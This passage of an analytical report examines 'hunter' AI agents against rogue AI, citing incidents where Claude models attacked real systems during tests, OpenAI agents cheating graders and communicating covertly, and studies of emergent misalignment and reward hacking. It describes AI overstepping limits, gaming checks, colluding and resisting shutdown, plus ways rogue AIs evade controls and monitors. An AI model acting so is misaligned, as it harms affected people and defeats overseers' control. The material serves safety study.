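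Some common controls show where the conflict comes from:

| Control on the hunter | How a rogue AI could exploit it |
| --- | --- |
| A person approves each removal | Move to another machine during the wait |
| The hunter may enter only certain networks | Keep copies everywhere else |
| The hunter cannot change its own methods | Learn them once and evade every copy |
| The hunter must not disrupt essential services | Hide in a hospital's computers |
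| Operators can stop every copy | Steal or forge the stop order |

Removing all five would give the hunter its best chance of winning, but it could then go anywhere and rewrite itself, and people could not stop it themselves. If it malfunctioned, they would need another hunter to stop it.

Alignment might help, because an agent whose goals reliably matched people's would need less control. Although the crisis would have begun because one developer failed to align an agent, another might have succeeded. That developer would have to be sure of this before releasing the hunter, and current tests cannot provide that assurance.

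### Whether more computing power would solve it

Vermeer's partial answer is that defenders could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on machines it had broken into. The hunter might then win despite its constraints, if more computing power makes it more capable in practice.

How far this works depends on the constraint. Suppose the hunter needs 30 minutes to work out each step and a person needs 10 minutes to approve it. With *c* times as much computing power, and assuming that the hunter's work speeds up in proportion, each step takes

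30/*c* + 10 minutes.

Ten times the computing power shortens each of the hunter's steps from 40 minutes to 13, which is fast enough to overtake a rogue AI that moves every 20 minutes. No amount of computing power is enough if the rogue AI moves every nine minutes, because human approval alone adds 10 minutes to each of the hunter's steps. Running more copies of the hunter doesn't shorten the approval, and a thousand copies that each need one every 13 minutes would need about 770 people giving approvals at any time.

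Extra computing power is more useful against constraints that make the hunter's work harder than against those that cause delays. A hunter that must not disrupt a hospital could use it to search for a safe way to remove the rogue AI. But more computing power would not get the hunter into a network it is forbidden to enter.

The rogue AI may not need to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer says that the hunter should be able to defeat an opponent with significant resources, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout. The defenders' advantage would be greatest against small models hidden on ovens and television boxes, where the main difficulty is finding them all. If a hunter removed 99% of a population that doubles every three days, the survivors would replace the losses in about 20 days.

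### Claude's attacks on real systems

Agents that attack on instruction already exist, and some have attacked the wrong targets. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target to break into and hidden information to find. The models were supposed to be in a simulation and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

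| Model | What it believed, by its own account | What it did | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | It was in a replica of the internet | Broke into a neighbouring system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
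| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems were part of the exercise | Took administrator access to an outside system and read someone's personal information | It ran out of its token budget |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

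The case of Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. At one point it noticed that a website's protection against bots seemed real and reasoned that attacking the site would be wrong if so, but one step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

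Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model attacked about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the computer it was contacting was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

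Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated the attack as permitted because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. Further proof that the company was real made no difference in replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

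### What this means for a hunter that picks its own targets

A hunter/killer AI would have to decide, on each computer, whether a program belonged to the rogue AI and whether it was allowed to remove it. Two Claude models failed at similar judgements, Mythos 5 about what was real and Opus 4.7 about permission. Nobody was trying to mislead those models, but the rogue AI would be trying to mislead the hunter. If a hunter searched a billion devices, of which a million were infected, and wrongly attacked 1% of the clean ones, it would damage about 10 million of them, more than the 8.5 million that CrowdStrike's faulty update reached.

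The hunter would find nothing on most of those devices. This is dangerous because three of the four Claude models started looking elsewhere after they lost their target or failed to find the hidden information. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with permission to give up without penalty if the test environment had failed, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Developers should therefore reward a hunter for reporting that a computer is clean as well as for removing copies.

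Operators would do better to enforce the hunter's limits through the credentials they give it than through reminders. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A hunter that worked for days without contact would have ample time to drift from its limits. However, a hunter skilled enough to break into computers might get around credential restrictions too.

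Vermeer mentions using a second AI as a guardrail. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to that reasoning and about 50% without it. A guardrail AI should therefore base at least part of its judgment on the hunter's actions alone, without seeing the hunter's justification for them.

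Newer models behaved better in a simulated test based on the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the test provokes bad behaviour, and that models are correct when they call it a simulation.

Anthropic's training decisions are also relevant to whether control must make an agent less effective. The company trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, but worried that these tasks made it lazy. Employees preferred a version trained without them, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers that choice a mistake, because the tasks probably reduced misaligned behaviour and were not particularly responsible for the laziness. Some of the apparent conflict between control and effectiveness in ordinary work was therefore not real.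 A fight against another AI would be a harder test, because the opponent could exploit any tendency to stop.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government would have to decide whether a rogue AI was behind a crisis before anyone released a hunter AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, reports how people handled that question in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with groups of 11 to 14 people who played senior US national security officials. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and researchers and analysts filled the rest.

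In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They recognised that they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

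They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Using a hunter/killer AI is not such a step. If the United States sent one into Chinese computers and China was innocent, China would see an American cyberattack in the middle of a crisis. But waiting for certainty would give a rogue AI more time to spread.

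Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. This weakly supports the third premise, that defenders will let their own agents act without approval, since people who want to attack but have no good way to do it may accept a risky one. However, Smith and colleagues do not report that any group chose to release an autonomous hunter. The players also learned for certain who the attacker was, which defenders in a real crisis might not know for months.

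### Stopping a rogue AI without chasing it

An AI needs computers, electricity and usually a network, and defenders can cut these off without finding every copy of the AI. Gruetzemacher would try cutting them off first. For an AI that actively resists, he proposes steps of increasing severity, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and computing centres. Shutting down power grids would be a last resort because it could endanger billions of people. For failures in which no AI is working against people, he prefers automatic circuit breakers, which should disconnect systems by default if the breakers fail.

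Some tools for cutting off access already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that stops agents by blocking their credentials. The product can halt a single request or a whole company's account. It should work on a company's own agents, but it cannot cancel a password that an agent has stolen from someone else.

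The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. An authority could then stop a rogue AI in a data centre by withholding the licence. Countries would have to agree to build the licence requirement into all advanced chips, and it would not affect chips already in use without it or small models on television boxes. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, look for safeguards in the limits of computation, information theory and physics, which bind even a superintelligent AI. Such safeguards would not require a defender to outthink the attacker, but people have to build them before the crisis.

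Isolation also has a serious weakness. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when people relax the restrictions. The surest remedy would be to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, but few governments would tolerate either for long. Backup systems for food, medicine and power would let them tolerate the disruption for longer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience for a different reason, to discourage rival states from attacking with AI, so the investment could be useful even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

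Gruetzemacher therefore thinks a hunter/killer AI would be more useful in the clean-up after isolation than in the initial emergency. He still expects it to need great freedom, but isolation should reduce that need considerably. A rogue AI that cannot move to another machine gains little while a person spends ten minutes checking whether the hunter has found the right program. Somebody also has to bring the hunter to each disconnected computer, as technicians carried Microsoft's repair tool from machine to machine after the CrowdStrike outage. A hunter that people install by hand does not need to spread by itself, and its operators can remove it the same way.

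## Experiments on training defenders against attackers

A hunter/killer AI, like most lesser defensive agents, would have to practise against attackers before anyone could rely on it. If that practice taught an agent to deceive its operators, resist a stop order or attack harmless programs, the fifth premise of the argument about rogue agents would be much stronger, because the training that improved defenders would also make them more dangerous. No published study appears to test this directly, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

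### How self-play works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. Self-play trains an attacker and a defender this way at the same time:

1. The attacker chooses an attack.
2. The defender responds.
3. A judge, which may be a program or another model, scores the result.
4. Training changes the defender to raise that score and the attacker to lower it.
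5. The two play again, each against a slightly better opponent.

The game is zero-sum if one side gains exactly what the other loses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the objective of such a game as

min over *A*, max over *D*, of E[*r*(*a*, *d*)].

Here *r* is the score for attack *a* and response *d*, and E is the average over many games. The defender's strategy *D* should make that average as high as possible, and the attacker's strategy *A* should make it as low as possible.

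Training rewards the defender only for its score, so the defender can ignore any harm that the score leaves out. For example, a defender protecting a web server might lose 10 points in each round in which the attacker gets in. If the attacker succeeds in 20% of rounds while the server is on, the defender loses an average of 2 points a round. It would lose nothing with the server off, so training would teach it to switch off the service it is supposed to protect.

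The designers could add a penalty for each round offline. Suppose they choose 3 points, although the harm to customers would justify 8.

| Attacker's success rate | Server on | Server off, no penalty | Server off, penalty of 3 | Server off, penalty of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −2 | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| 40% | −4 | 0 | −3 | −8 |

At first the penalty of 3 seems to work, because staying online lowers the score by only 2. But self-play improves the attacker, and once it succeeds in 40% of rounds, switching off scores better again. A test early in training would miss the designers' mistake.

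Liu and colleagues prove that if both sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, so the defender always has a safe option. A model that refused every request would also satisfy this guarantee, just as a defender could protect a server by switching it off. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" here means only that the judge rated the answer safe.

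### Defenders in simulated networks

Researchers often train network defenders in CybORG, an open-source simulator. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests that use CybORG. In CAGE 2, the defender protects a small company network. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the attacker follows one of three fixed strategies, including doing nothing, so this is not self-play. Simulated employees use the network and set off false alarms.

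A perfect score is 0, and the defender can only lose points. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the losses for each turn:

- 0.1 points for each ordinary computer the attacker controls, except the first
- 1 point for each server the attacker controls
- 1 point if the defender restores a machine to its original state, which interrupts its service
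- 10 points if the attacker disrupts a machine

If an attacker would hold an ordinary computer for eight more turns, the defender loses 0.8 points by leaving it infected and 1 point by restoring it. A defender that maximises its score should therefore leave the computer infected, unless the attacker could use it to reach something more valuable.

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning entry lost an average of 8.09 points in 100-turn games against the attacker it did worst against. It concludes that on average the attacker never took over the operational server, because even one turn of control loses the defender 10 points. But the average doesn't rule out occasional takeovers. If the attacker held the server for ten turns in one game out of 20, the average loss would rise by only 5 points.

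Flaws in the simulator may also have affected what defenders learned. According to *CybORG++* (2024), some defensive actions in CAGE 2 did not work as intended, the defender reliably lost points only for certain kinds of break-in, and it could not see some break-ins.

Mujtaba and colleagues at the US software company Kitware deliberately left three important servers (a database server, a log-in server and a web server) out of the defender's score, but let the attacker target them. The defender earned the best score of all those compared, but the three servers suffered about as much damage as under a program that only watched.

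The researchers then trained defenders with a bonus for protecting the neglected servers. On a network of 16 computers, about 91% of such a defender's actions served the goal the researchers had set. On the largest networks, which had up to 61 computers, that share fell towards zero. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare for the defender to learn from.

The alternative, which worked at every size, leaves the trained defender unchanged and mixes its choices with those of a second policy that favours the neglected servers. Giving the second policy full control made nearly all actions serve the goal but lowered the original score. An operator can change the mix while the defender is running, which makes the system easier to correct than one that needs retraining whenever priorities change.

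These results do not show that a trained defender would work on a new network, because Mujtaba and colleagues trained new defenders for each network size. A defender has 178 possible actions on the smallest network and 673 on the largest. A change of attacker can also cause problems. One type of defender trained with the bonus scored worse than the ordinary defender against an attacker it had not met in training.

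In the later CAGE 4 challenge, defenders lose points when simulated employees cannot do their work, according to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024). This penalty should discourage defenders from switching everything off.

The known failures in these simulations are forms of neglect. The defenders could hardly have done anything worse, such as deceiving an operator or resisting a stop order, because they are usually small neural networks that choose from a list of actions, and the simulations include no operators or stop orders.

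### Self-play between language models

Language models can deceive people and disobey instructions, so experiments with them are more informative. In Liu and colleagues' design, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to mislead the defender, which then answers it. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so refusing everything is a losing strategy.

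*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that use tools. Its attacker invents whole tasks, including the tool descriptions and the data the tools return. The defender gains a point for staying safe and another for completing the legitimate part of the task, and loses a point for each failure.

| Study and model | Successful attacks, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
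| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 74%, 37% | Answers 96% of harmless requests, 96% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 68%, 21% | Answers 92% of harmless requests, 95% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 49%, 18% | Solves 22% of multi-step tool tasks, 48% |

Much of the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from letting the attacker learn. When they kept the attacker fixed, 31% of attacks still succeeded after training. The success rate fell to 23% when the attacker could learn, and to 18% after they gave more weight to the most instructive tasks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a larger attacker also produced a more robust defender.

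Training can make defenders refuse too many harmless requests. Liu and colleagues compared their method with LLM-LAT, which stopped nearly all harmful answers but reduced the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 92% to 0.4%. In *MAGIC* (2026), defenders became overcautious when they trained without an adapting attacker. Self-play does not always prevent this. The defender in *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests in several settings.

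OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent models. The defenders earned their reward by resisting an attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time when it hid instructions in data from the model's tools.

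This kind of training also produces strong attackers. Wang and colleagues' attacker raised its success rate against the original defender from 56% to 93%, and from 12% to 23% against GPT-5, which it had never trained against. The final defender still failed on about half of the final attacker's tasks. Liu and colleagues' attacker and defender are the same model with different instructions, so anyone who has the safer model also has the attacker. A company that trained a network defender this way would have to guard it carefully.

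These defenders are safer in that they are harder to manipulate. They win by refusing or ignoring something and don't need to disconnect a machine or delete another program, so their results are weak evidence about an agent that can do those things. Resistance to manipulation also did not prevent GPT-5.6 Sol from taking part in the July attack on Hugging Face, since no outsider had tricked it. OpenAI attributes its involvement to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents.

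### When bad habits spread beyond the training task

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that this happened about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

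Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with a broader test. Training GPT-4o on insecure code increased its deception by 23 percentage points and its misalignment on their general test by 13. But only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task, so stopping training early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of the skill. Early stopping may be harder with self-play, because the opponent keeps improving and the task is never finished.

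Standard tests can also miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in a standard test, but 22% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove this effect. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to questions that resembled its training data even when that data presented insecure code as educational.

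A defensive agent may have to learn to write attack code for good reasons, and it will work mostly with code and logs. If its training left this kind of misalignment, a test in ordinary conversation might not detect it, even though the code and logs in the agent's daily work could trigger it.

Reward hacking can spread to other behaviour in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in realistic training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheats, but does not become more misaligned in general.

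Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and told it about ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat. One of the misalignment tests gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, which is close to the resistance to correction that matters in a defensive agent.

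The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model endorsed this view when asked, even under pressure. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A defender's stated values may therefore predict poorly how further training will change it.

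Inoculation prompting has limits too. Jose and Stastny cite work at AISI that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated almost every time with the inoculation instruction and almost never without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the instruction could bring misalignment back, though less often when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. A network defender would also have to recognise when the instruction's permission no longer applied. Claude Mythos 5 might not have recognised this, since it treated real systems as part of an exercise.

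Removing opportunities to cheat avoids that difficulty. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers of that language model used a dedicated agent to look for exploits in their training tasks and kept fixing the tasks until the agent found none. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five countermeasures for cases where the training data are themselves harmful. The best was to mix in ordinary examples, selected because aligned and misaligned models differed in how well they predicted them.

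Developers cannot yet predict which training will cause harm. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings where a model could please certain users by giving harmful advice or flattering their politics. Larger models exploited those users less in one setting (a correlation of −0.84 with size) and more in the other two (0.81 and 0.72). Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would exploit users. Good behaviour in a coding exercise is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave after training in network defence.

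### What OpenAI found in its agents' training

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the July attack in the training of the models involved. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a security flaw that let it reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

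OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common in one run for the research model that led the attack. The models sometimes tried to fool the automatic graders by erasing or altering their own outputs and message logs. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

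Persistence made this worse. Tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. A defensive agent would need to be similarly persistent.

The unauthorised communication probably began with legitimate training. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they kept trying to communicate when the tool was unavailable. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

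OpenAI has shown that training rewarded some of this behaviour and that parts of it became more common. It plausibly infers that this helped cause the July attack. But it does not report a comparison run without the flawed tasks, so the models' growing abilities could explain part of the increase. Its examples also come from ordinary work with software and websites, and none involves defending a network.

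OpenAI plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently during training and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. It also wants to train agents to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels, so training against attackers could become part of the remedy.

### An experiment that would test the worry directly

Mujtaba and colleagues write that the alignment of network defenders has received little attention. The shutdown experiments described earlier did not use models trained as defenders, and the cheating models in Jose and Stastny's study had no opponent. The evidence suggests that agents cooperate too much with one another rather than being hostile. OpenAI's agents helped each other to cheat, and other models have acted to prevent the shutdown of their peers, but nobody had trained any of these models to hunt other agents.

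A direct test could start with identical copies of a capable language model and give them the same amount of training in simulated networks:

| Training | Opponent | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender with flawed scoring | Attacker that learns | The agent can cheat |
| Defender with sound scoring | Attacker that learns | Researchers have removed the known ways to cheat |
| Technician with flawed scoring | None, only accidental faults | The agent can cheat |
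| Technician with sound scoring | None, only accidental faults | Researchers have removed the known ways to cheat |

Researchers would then put every agent through the same trials. They could ask each agent to report on an incident in which it wrongly disconnected a hospital, send it a genuine stop order during an attack, and place an unfamiliar but harmless agent on its network. Each trial should have one version set in a computer network and another in an unrelated office task, because misalignment may appear only in settings that resemble training. The trials should also look as little like tests as possible.

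Researchers would need about 600 trials for each kind of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 2% to 5%. They would also have to repeat the training, since even 10,000 trials of one model measure only that model's behaviour. If they trained five defenders and five technicians, the chance that every defender would misbehave more than every technician by luck would be 1 in 252.

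If defenders misbehaved more than technicians only when the scoring let them cheat, developers could concentrate on fixing the scoring. If defenders misbehaved more even with sound scoring, competition with an attacker would be a likely cause, and better scoring would not be enough.
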